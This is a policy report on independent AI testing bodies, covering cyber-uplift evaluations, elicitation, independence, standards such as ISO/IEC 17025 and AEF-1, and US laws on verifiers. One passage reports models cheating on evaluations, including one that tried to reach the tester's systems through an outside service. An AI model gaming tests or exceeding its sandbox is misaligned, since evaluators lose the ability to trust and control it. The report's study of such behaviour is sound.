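# Testing bodies for AI safety: the staff, methods and independence they need

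## What an AI testing body does

An AI testing body is an organisation outside an AI company that tests the company's models, or checks its claims about safety, and reports what it finds. Some are government institutes, some are nonprofits, and some are firms that sell testing. They work mostly on "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They usually test for serious harm, such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards hold up against people who try to get round them. Developers use the results when they decide whether to release a model and under what restrictions. The field is young and small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (September 2026), Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, counted a few dozen such organisations worldwide.

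An AI testing body's basic work is to run evaluations. An evaluation is a test or set of tests that measures what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing.

### One test from question to finding

A testing body that wants to know whether a new model could help a novice carry out a cyberattack must narrow the question before testing it. It has to define the novice and the target, and work out how far the novice would get with a search engine alone. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, calls this step risk modelling, which means tracing how a particular ability, such as writing code, could lead to a particular harm. Without it, according to AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024), evaluators cannot translate test results into assessments of risk.

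AISI commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to test almost exactly this question. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the randomised trial. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on hacking challenges. Half had leading AI models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. The "uplift" from AI, meaning the difference in success between the two groups, was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. On the easiest chain of challenges, AI raised the novices' completion rate by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for technical participants. Almost everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

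RAND published those results in late May 2026. Four weeks later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that they gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running models available in April. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using plain prompts that contained no real security knowledge. RAND's trial had measured what people could do by chatting with 2025 models, so it was already out of date as evidence that novices could not mount such attacks when it was published. The retest changed both the model and the way of using it, so nobody can tell from the two studies how much of the improvement came from each.

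A poor choice of tasks can also make a dangerous model look safe. Cyber testers often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a hidden string of characters inside a target computer system. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, advises reviewers to ask whether such exercises test real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. AISI found that the same model's results vary greatly from one area of cybersecurity to another, so a low score in one area is little guide to how much a model could help in the others. AISI also recommends partial credit for milestones, because all-or-nothing scoring hides the progress of a model that fails only at the last step. Tasks can also be too easy. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,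 whose ten members include the UK, the US and Kenya, warns against "saturated" tests, on which strong models all score too high to be told apart.

The testing body then needs the right version of the model. AISI asks developers for a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to turn off other safeguards. Otherwise the results reflect both the model's ability and its refusals. In the RAND trial, half of the people with AI met refusals, and 40 per cent of those had to follow up three times or more. Refusals belong in the measurement when testers want to know how much the released product helps a novice, but they make the model look weaker than it is when testers want to know what it could do for someone who had got past the safeguards.

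Testers often have little time. Dave Kasten of the nonprofit Palisade Research told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model and cut back its plans to fit, but received only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, states that independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more. AISI estimated in 2024 that automated tests alone take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and that full expert attacks on a model can take several weeks, so a tester with four days can do little beyond the lightest kind of work.

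A tester also needs a harness, which is the software, tools, prompts and budgets placed around a model during a test. A bare model only produces text, and the harness lets it run commands, read the results and try again. The effort to get a model's best performance is called elicitation, and a tester who does too little of it will mistake a poor set-up for a lack of ability. A small token budget can cause this mistake by itself. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write, and testers cap their number to keep costs down. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), a study with the commercial tester Irregular, found that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30 per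 cent at 50 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model with less than 30 million tokens could break one simulated network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The tester runs each task many times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and then scores the runs. Another language model often does the scoring, and the International Network wants testers to check a sample of its scores against human judgement. If a task is broken and nobody can solve it, the model's failures look like inability. When AISI ran such a task by accident, the model tried to get round it by running code on an outside service to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

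That episode comes from AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), which found that every model it examined broke the rules of its tasks some of the time. Cheating causes the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. AISI's staff read transcripts by hand to catch it, but testers seldom have time for this before a release. Set-up mistakes can also make a model look too capable. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test in which two OpenAI models took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. A misconfigured router had let them skip part of the intended attack. AISI disclosed the mistake. It also disclosed that it had not measured how much the models would help a human attacker, which is what the novice question is about.

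Finally, the testing body writes up its findings. In November 2025 METR, a nonprofit tester, disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post on the model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the cuts from a similar review of its GPT-5 evaluation changed neither the conclusions nor the tone. There is no sign that he was wrong, but readers have only METR's word for it. Wording can also mislead without any pressure. Aguirre and colleagues wrote of "limited evidence" of uplift, which an official could easily take for evidence of no uplift, but a trial of 157 people, split by skill and by access to AI, can miss a real effect.

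Anyone who uses such a finding relies on the tester's staff, methods and independence. Staff have to know enough about attacks to choose informative tasks and to notice when a task is broken. Methods have to be repeatable (the same team would get the same result again), reproducible (a different team would get it too) and valid (the result accurately reflects attacks outside the test). The tester's independence determines who sets the deadline, who picks the version of the model, and who has final say over the text.

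### Testing the model and checking the tester

Evaluation, audit and certification are different kinds of work, though people use the words interchangeably. An audit checks a company's claims and practices against stated criteria, and may or may not include tests of its models. In the cyber example, an evaluator would measure how much help the model gives, while an auditor would check whether the company ran the tests its own safety policy promised and whether the results justified the release. In certification, an outside body formally states that a product or process meets a written requirement. AISI judged in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a model as safe. Two years later, researchers told NPR that test results still often fail to predict how a system will behave in the real world.

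Accreditation applies to the tester, not the model. An authoritative body examines a laboratory, auditor or certifier and formally recognises that it is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work. Accreditation for cyber testing, for example, would not cover biology. Designation is a government's decision that an organisation may act as an approved tester under a law, and a government may or may not require accreditation first. For AI, much of this system is new or missing. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in August 2025 that accreditation standards were at an early stage. In US bills and laws, "independent verification organisations" are outside bodies that a state would license or designate to assess AI systems.

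### What independence consists of

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for independence, which go beyond who pays for the testing. Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must have the practical ability to run the tests and repeat them. They must also have the means to keep doing so over time. The paper treats all three as necessary, and a tester can easily meet one without meeting the others.

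SecureBio had some freedom to publish, since it could tell the public that it had received less time than agreed, but it did not have enough days to do the work. For a tester like METR, the weak point can be continuity. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies provide the access and tokens that it uses for them, and it has said that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. That is a conflict of interest, a stake that could sway a tester's judgement whether or not it does. A proposal in Tech Policy Press for funding small testers pointed out that those with fragile funding are more exposed, because they can come to depend on money from the companies that they assess.

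### Who tests now

Governments run some testing bodies, including AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July 2026, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The nonprofit METR focuses on how far models can work on their own, and it also tests some released models without the developer's involvement. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind the AEF-1 standard. Commercial firms such as Irregular also test models. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reported that the model had found and exploited several previously unknown software flaws that its predecessor missed.

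The developers' own teams test the same models, often before anyone else can. The usual complaint against relying on them is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, then chief executive of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, said in a keynote recorded in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. Companies also control what the public sees afterwards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI had raised some of Astra's published figures after launch and was still changing others. There may be innocent reasons for the changes, but outsiders cannot check them.

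Still, developers do several things better. Their staff know how they built the model and can test it during development. In August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased Astra, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could no longer rule out critical hacking ability. Developers can also test on a larger scale. OpenAI reported a simulation on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Astra, and no outside tester has access to anything like that. The Frontier Model Forum, which gives the companies' own view, accordingly sees outside testers as a complement who can confirm a company's results, try different methods, or supply expertise that the company lacks. This division of labour is sensible as far as it goes, but the company chooses when to call in outsiders, and the promises that leading developers made in autumn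 2026 to work with outside evaluators were voluntary.

The evidence on how well testers meet the three needs is uneven. Written standards and laws show what testers are required to do, but not whether they comply. Incident reports show that a particular failure can happen, but not how often. Controlled experiments can measure how much a score changes when only the set-up changes, and joint tests between national institutes can show where separate teams differ on the same task. Other industries have much longer records of what inspectors do when the inspected company pays them, but these apply to AI only by analogy. Reports from evaluators inside AI companies describe what closer access revealed, though the people describing it had usually agreed to the terms of that access. Funding records and surveys can establish who pays whom and how many qualified people there are, but they cannot show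 that money changed a finding.

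## Written standards for competent and impartial testing

Laboratories that test drinking water, steel and children's toys have followed a common standard, ISO/IEC 17025, since 1999. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which write voluntary technical standards for most industries, last revised it in 2017. It applies to any laboratory, so an AI testing body could in principle follow it too. In practice, AI testers can meet some of its requirements fairly easily and others hardly at all.

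### What ISO/IEC 17025 requires

Under ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory must continually look for risks to its impartiality, such as those from its ownership, finances, contracts and staff, and be able to show how it removes or reduces each one. It may accept payment from the company whose product it tests, as commercial laboratories commonly do. An AI testing body can meet much of this requirement today, because it mostly involves recording relationships honestly. METR, for instance, would have to record its reliance on developers for access and tokens as a risk. Reducing that risk is harder, since only the developer can give METR an unreleased model.

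The laboratory must also set out what education, training and experience each job needs, authorise people for specific tasks, and keep checking their work. An AI tester can write down such requirements, but an outsider has little to compare them with. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet.

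The requirement for validated methods is the hardest to meet. A laboratory that uses a published standard method only has to show that it can carry the method out properly, but one that designs its own method has to validate it by gathering evidence that it suits its intended use. AI testers design many of their own tests, so they usually have to do this validation. Kalkar and colleagues stress that an evaluator can apply a method correctly even when the method cannot support the claim people want to make from it.

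Laboratories usually validate a method by trying it on a sample with a known value, by changing the conditions to see how much the result moves, or by comparing its results with those of another method or laboratory. A chemist, for example, can check a balance with a certified weight. AI testers have no equivalent, because there is no model with an agreed level of hacking ability on which to try a new test. They can keep an old open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, and run it alongside every new one. If the old model's score shifts by more than chance would explain, something in the set-up has changed. This check detects changes in the test, but it does not show what score would mean danger outside the test.

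AI testers can change the test conditions more easily, as AISI did when it raised token budgets and saw models solve tasks they had failed. Comparing test results with real events matters most and is hardest. Kalkar and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licensing guidance covers comparing computer predictions of reactor accidents with experimental data, but AI testers cannot stage an AI-assisted attack on a working power grid to check a test's prediction.

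A laboratory's report has to identify the item it tested, and its results apply only to that item. This is a problem for AI models because a developer can change a model that runs on its own servers, or the safeguards around it, without changing the product's name. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose tying each finding to a specific version and setting, and having the evaluator review it whenever the developer updates the model.

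The laboratory must also estimate its measurement uncertainty, meaning how far its result could be from the true value. Testers can estimate part of this with ordinary statistics. If a model solves a hacking task in 3 of 10 attempts, its measured success rate is 30 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval narrows to about 22 to 40 per cent. Testers can already narrow the interval this way if they can pay for more attempts.

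That interval covers only chance variation between attempts. It leaves out the choice of tasks, the harness, errors by the scoring model, and weak elicitation, which lowers the score. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR that each step from testing a model, to testing a system, to testing several agents together adds more sources of variance to the result. Where a laboratory cannot calculate the uncertainty strictly, ISO/IEC 17025 lets it estimate the uncertainty from its understanding of the method or from practical experience. An AI tester could meet this requirement with a reasoned written judgement, though readers would have to take more on trust than they would for a chemical test.

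Records must be detailed enough for the laboratory to repeat the work under conditions as close as possible to the original. Record-keeping is easier for AI testers than for chemists, since a computer can log every prompt, reply and setting. But a chemist can often keep part of the sample, while an AI model stays with its developer. Once the developer withdraws a test version, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, even with a complete log.

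A laboratory needs a documented process for complaints, and someone who did not do the disputed work must decide or approve the outcome. A testing body with a handful of staff may struggle to find such a person. The rule would still be useful, because a developer that disputed a finding could file a complaint instead of pressing for changes to the report.

The confidentiality rule in ISO/IEC 17025 fits public AI testing badly. A laboratory must keep what it learns while working for a customer confidential unless the customer agrees to publication or the law requires disclosure. This suits a steelmaker having its own beams tested, but if an AI developer commissioned the test, an accredited laboratory could find a serious danger and tell only the developer.

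### Who checks the laboratory

Customers usually look for accreditation as evidence that a laboratory meets ISO/IEC 17025. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, sends assessors to examine the laboratory's documents and watch its staff at work. ISO/IEC 17011 requires accreditation bodies to be competent and impartial, and bars them from selling the kind of testing or certification that they accredit. Accreditation bodies in different countries also examine one another, so that customers abroad can accept accredited laboratories' results. To accredit AI testers, an accreditation body would need assessors who understood the work, drawn from what Kalkar and colleagues describe as a small pool that overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff and contractors.

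Accreditation bodies also look at how laboratories do in proficiency tests. In a typical scheme, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares each result with a reference value or the group's results. A laboratory whose result is far off has to find out why. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the organisers. Kalkar and colleagues want similar tests for individual AI evaluators, and suggest mixing them into routine work so that the evaluators do not know which cases are tests.

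An organiser could also do this for whole testing bodies, by giving a dozen of them the same model and question and comparing their findings. This would expose careless testers, but without a reference value it could show only whether the bodies agreed. If all twelve put too little effort into elicitation, they would agree on a wrong answer.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for a different kind of body, one that audits and certifies companies' AI management systems against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines a company uses to run its AI work. The auditors check, for example, that the company assesses the risks of its systems and that somebody is responsible for them, and they check the records to see whether people follow the routines.

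Auditors working to ISO/IEC 42006 do not have to test the model. A company could therefore hold a valid certificate and still release a model that gave excellent help with breaking into networks, as long as it had assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for accepting it. Similarly, a quality certificate shows that a steelworks has a system for inspecting its beams, but it takes a load test to show how much weight a beam will bear. Kalkar and colleagues list ISO/IEC 42006 among the standards to draw on when approving outside verifiers. That standard would suit a body that audits safety procedures, but a body that runs hacking tests needs something closer to ISO/IEC 17025.

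### Minimum conditions for an evaluation: AEF-1

ISO/IEC 17025 works best when the laboratory holds the sample it is testing. AI testers often do not hold the system they are testing, and the AI Evaluator Forum wrote the AEF-1 standard with that problem in mind. AEF-1 dates from December 2025 and comes with a checklist, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

Adan and colleagues summarise AEF-1's main conditions. The evaluator needs at least "open-ended query access", meaning the freedom to put its own questions to the model, and ideally access to the model's internal workings. It also needs enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests, and enough time for a thorough assessment. It must control the scope of the evaluation, the methods and how the results are presented. AEF-1 also has rules on conflicts of interest, which Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in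 AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, considers full of loopholes.

SecureBio, which helped to develop the standard, has published an account of how it meets each condition. It asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the developer will release, and for another without safety filters or safety training. If it thinks its access was too limited, it says so in its public report. The report also lists the evaluations SecureBio ran, the tools and settings it used, and how long it had access to the model.

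SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication, and they can point out confidential business information for it to remove. Developers have no authority to remove unfavourable results, and SecureBio indicates whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. Readers can therefore learn that something was removed and whether it materially affects the conclusions, which ISO/IEC 17025 alone would not guarantee. However, readers still depend on SecureBio's own description of its conduct.

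AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation, whereas accreditation applies to a laboratory and a kind of work. A testing body can therefore meet AEF-1's conditions one month and miss them the next because a developer gave it less time. Adan and colleagues also note that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator has enough access to be worth assessing. A tester that cannot get access can use AEF-1 to identify what it lacks, but not to obtain it.

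The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter published in September 2026 with more than 100 signatories, addressed evaluators who work inside companies. It called on companies to use several evaluation organisations with different expertise and to let them publish their disagreements. It said no frontier AI company should own or govern such an organisation, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings. The signatories also wanted evaluators to examine companies' training, deployment and oversight practices as well as their models, which extends the work from evaluation into auditing.

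### How much confidence an audit can give

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest plan for such audits. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could expect more work if companies adopted the plan. The plan would give auditors deep, secure access to information that the company does not publish.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how far outsiders can trust an audit's conclusions. The levels do not grade the model's safety, so a high-level audit could establish with great confidence that a model was dangerous.

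At AAL-1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. They can describe the system's properties but can say little about the company itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI generally and describe it as the peak of current practice. They observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which suggests that many do not reach even AAL-1, the lowest level.

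AAL-2 requires auditors to see more non-public information, check more of what the company tells them, and examine risks across the company. For example, an auditor might read the minutes of the meeting that approved a release instead of accepting a summary. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach this level soon. This level requires wider access than auditors usually get, but no scientific breakthrough.

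AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet achievable, technically or organisationally. Auditors at these levels would make even fewer assumptions than at lower ones and would cover the full range of relevant company systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they would verify continuously and could rule out significant deception by the company itself. To be sure that a company had no undisclosed model, for instance, an auditor would need a trustworthy account of how the company had used all of its computing power, which no auditor can yet obtain. Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots on these methods.

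Time limits matter at every level. Brundage and colleagues write that an accurate conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks" as the developer adjusts the model or the software around it. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one fails. ISO/IEC 17025 limits a result to the item tested, but it does not require the laboratory to keep checking whether that item is still the one in use.

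### What a report should disclose

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of what readers need to know to interpret a test. It presents a reporting template based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with ten experts. The template covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

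Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports on frontier models from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. They gave each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 on what they evaluated, but only 0.35 on access and resources and 0.15 on selection and payment, which the template groups under "integrity". No report scored 2 on access. All seven reports from Apollo Research, AISI and METR scored 0 on integrity, and the only three that scored above 0 came from developers.

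These scores measure only disclosure. A report that explained why nobody had reviewed it would get full marks for review. Google's paper on its Gemini 1.5 model had the highest average, 1.44. The reports predate AEF-1, so they are a poor guide to what testers disclose now. The reports do show that, without an agreed format, even respected testers left out facts that readers would need to judge their independence.

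### A two-week test through a public interface

Suppose a small testing body spends ten working days investigating whether a newly released model helps novices carry out cyberattacks. It buys ordinary access through the developer's public interface, tells the developer nothing, and publishes its findings.

| Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025: impartiality | Probably met | The developer neither pays for the test nor approves the report |
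| ISO/IEC 17025: competent staff | Unclear | The tester can document its staff's skills, but no recognised qualification exists |
| ISO/IEC 17025: validated method | Probably not met | The tester has no reference model, and little time to study how its own tasks behave |
| ISO/IEC 17025: uncertainty | Partly met | Repeated runs give a confidence interval, but the effect of refusals and weak elicitation remains a guess |
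| ISO/IEC 17025: records | Partly met | The tester can log every exchange, but cannot keep the model |
| AEF-1: access | Bare minimum | The tester can ask what it likes, but cannot remove safeguards or see inside the model |
| AEF-1: resources | Probably not met | It has half of the 20 working days that AEF-1 describes as often necessary |
| AEF-1: freedom of analysis | Met | The tester chooses the methods and controls the text |
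| AEF-1: transparency | Met if the report is thorough | Nothing stops the tester from describing its methods and limits |
| AI Assurance Levels | Below AAL-1 | The tester sees no non-public information |

The test is strong on independence but weak on evidence. The tester's access is also insecure. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats, and a stream of hacking questions might get an account closed. The tester could ask the developer for two more weeks and a version of the model without safeguards. That would improve the evidence, but the developer would then have a say in the timetable, and perhaps in the report.

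How much these failures matter depends on the result. If the model guides novices through a realistic attack, the finding stands despite the short time and limited access, because one well-documented success shows that the model can do it. A finding that the model gives no useful help is much weaker, because refusals or weak elicitation could explain it. The testers could then honestly conclude only that this product, with its safeguards on, gave no measurable help on these tasks during those two weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would accept a well-supported finding of insufficient evidence as a valid outcome, so that a company could not gain by withholding access.

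### Whether it is too early for standards

Some standards writers worry about prescribing methods before anyone knows which ones work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) planned a first draft of a general standard for AI testing that would not prescribe particular methods, because the field was changing so fast. Experience with cyber testing supports that caution. A standard built around people chatting with a model, as in RAND's trial, would have missed the coding agent that solved the same challenges a few weeks after the trial's results came out.

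The danger is smaller for ISO/IEC 17025 and AEF-1 than for a standard that names particular tests, because neither specifies which hacking tasks an AI tester must use. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that any method it uses works, and a laboratory can replace an outdated method if it validates the new one. But validation takes time, and a tester with a few days before a release may have to choose between an older, validated method and a newer one that suits the model better.

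Standards that do not prescribe methods are more open to a different objection, that testers will reduce them to paperwork. Kalkar and colleagues warn that evaluation could become a commodity, with checklists that strip out scientific rigour and context. A company buying a test mainly to show that it has one would have reason to choose the cheapest tester that could complete the checklist. Readers might then trust a weak result more because it cited a standard.

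One proposal is to introduce requirements in stages. A standards-setting body would separate the questions that testers can already answer reliably from those that still lack a sound method. At first, states or other approving bodies would examine what they can already check, such as technical expertise, knowledge of the subject and quality management. They would require validated methods as these became available. Until then, testers would have to disclose when no reliable method existed for a question they were asked to answer. Inspectors would also examine a sample of finished evaluations, some chosen at random, because this check is harder to pass with paperwork alone.

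This is a better plan than waiting for the science to mature, since companies are already releasing models based on unvalidated tests, but it depends on somebody carrying out the later stages. If the early requirements became permanent, testers could earn approval for their expertise and tidy records while nobody established whether their tests worked. Forensic science had a similar problem. American courts accepted bite-mark evidence for decades before a council of presidential advisers reported in 2016 that the method lacked scientific validity, and by then many experts and prosecutors had a stake in it. Kalkar and colleagues would give the job of validation to research bodies and measurement institutes, separate from the testers, but no institution yet has the authority to decide that a method is ready.

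## Laws and official schemes that approve AI testers

Lawmakers have started deciding who may test or audit AI systems before anyone has settled which test methods work. By December 2026, California, Illinois and Connecticut had each enacted a law on outside auditors or verifiers, and a bill for national licensing was pending in a House committee. None of the state schemes is running yet. They differ most in whether a government approves the tester and whether any developer has to hire one.

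| Law | Who approves the tester | On what proof | Who must be tested, and how often | How a tester loses approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Qualifications, proposed methods, independence | Nobody | Under procedures the agency must write by 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Same agency, through a compulsory register from 2029 | The auditor's description of itself and its procedures | Nobody | Any violation can lead to removal |
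| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | None goes to the state | Large developers, yearly from 2028 | There is no approval to lose |
| Connecticut pilot | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five bodies | Proposed risk levels, metrics, methods and staff | Nobody; companies volunteer | Misleading or ineffective checks, lack of independence, harm that exposes a flaw in the checks |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Department of Commerce | Independence from the AI industry and an adequate plan | Very large developers, at least every six months | Misleading plan, lost independence, obsolete methods, failure of models it verified |

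### California

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write the rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical experts, how it handles conflicts of interest, and whether it is free from control by the company it assesses. An IVO may take payment from that company at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

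No developer has to hire an IVO, but the law offers a modest reason to, because a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant, though not conclusive. An earlier version would have created a commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law instead leaves the agency to identify existing standards with help from working groups, so nobody will know for some time how demanding designation is.

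AB 1405, which became law the same day, is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A capability test unconnected to any duty under state law appears to fall outside that definition, so METR or SecureBio could probably go on testing models without registering.

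To register, an auditor describes its services, any accreditations it holds, the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are valid. The law does not require the agency to check that basis before listing the auditor, so an auditor with a poor method could register by describing it accurately. The agency must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. It can investigate after someone reports a violation, and can remove the auditor after giving it a chance to fix or contest the problem. Accountants licensed in California can meet the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

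The registered auditor must not audit its own work, and cannot assign someone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past 12 months. Earlier drafts of the law also barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the enacted version only bars individuals from seeking or accepting one while they are working on the audit. An auditor could therefore give a company a favourable report and apply for a job there immediately afterwards.

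### Illinois

Illinois requires independent audits of frontier AI developers but does not require the auditors to be officially approved. It is the first state to mandate such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. From January 2028, each company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's main section, which requires it to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

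The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fees cannot depend on its findings. The state keeps no list of acceptable auditors, so the developer judges whether its auditor qualifies and would learn it was wrong only if the Attorney General sued.

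This audit examines the company's conduct and does not have to include testing a model, so a company could pass by running a promised test that was too easy to reveal anything. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the company may insist on review at its own premises and forbid note-taking. The audit report has to name the people involved, describe any conflicts of interest and explain the method, which supplies some of the information that Staufer and colleagues found missing from earlier evaluation reports.

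The company then publishes a redacted copy within 30 days and sends it to the state. The penalty for skipping the audit is at most $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company covered, and at most $3 million for later violations. These penalties are small enough that damage to a company's reputation may matter more.

### Connecticut

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot program for outside verification of AI models, running from October 2027 to March 2031. The Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs), and verification is voluntary for companies. A verified company could use its verification as evidence when a private party sues over an injury or property damage within the IVO's approved scope, but not when the state brings a case.

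Under the statute, each applicant proposes which harms it will cover, what level of risk is acceptable, and what measurements would show that a model meets that level. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that has spent two years developing the IVO approach, instead describes the state as setting the safety outcomes. The department can reject a lax proposal, but two approved IVOs could still hold the same model to different levels of risk, and a company would have a reason to prefer the looser one.

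Connecticut's commissioner can revoke an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that its programme claimed to prevent, and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the programme's methods. IVOs must also reassess a model after a material change, so an old certificate should not carry over to the changed version. The department's evaluation of the pilot is due by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts. That is probably long enough to find out whether companies take part, but not whether verified models cause less harm.

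### The federal bills

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal testing body, would have licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to oversee catastrophic risk from frontier models. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported a penalty of $1 million per violation and industry complaints about an "aggressive auditing regime".

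The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) followed in July and is more detailed. It moves licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would need a yearly compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor would not need a licence. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to retain a licensed IVO to assess its models continuously, including those used only inside the company.

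The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, as well as whether the company follows its own rules. The bill counts safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Its definition of an assessment does not mention testing the model, so the amount of testing would depend on later regulations and on the plan each IVO submits. The IVO would report at least every six months, and within seven days if it decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

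Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. Officials could also see the unredacted version and challenge redactions in the public one. These terms are much better than those in Illinois. However, a licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That immunity may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the work, but the main deterrent to carelessness would then be the threat of losing the licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models that the IVO had verified fell short, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

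LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as introduced on 23 July and pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the incoming Democratic majorities to press for frontier safety rules, with some Republican support, but considers the scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

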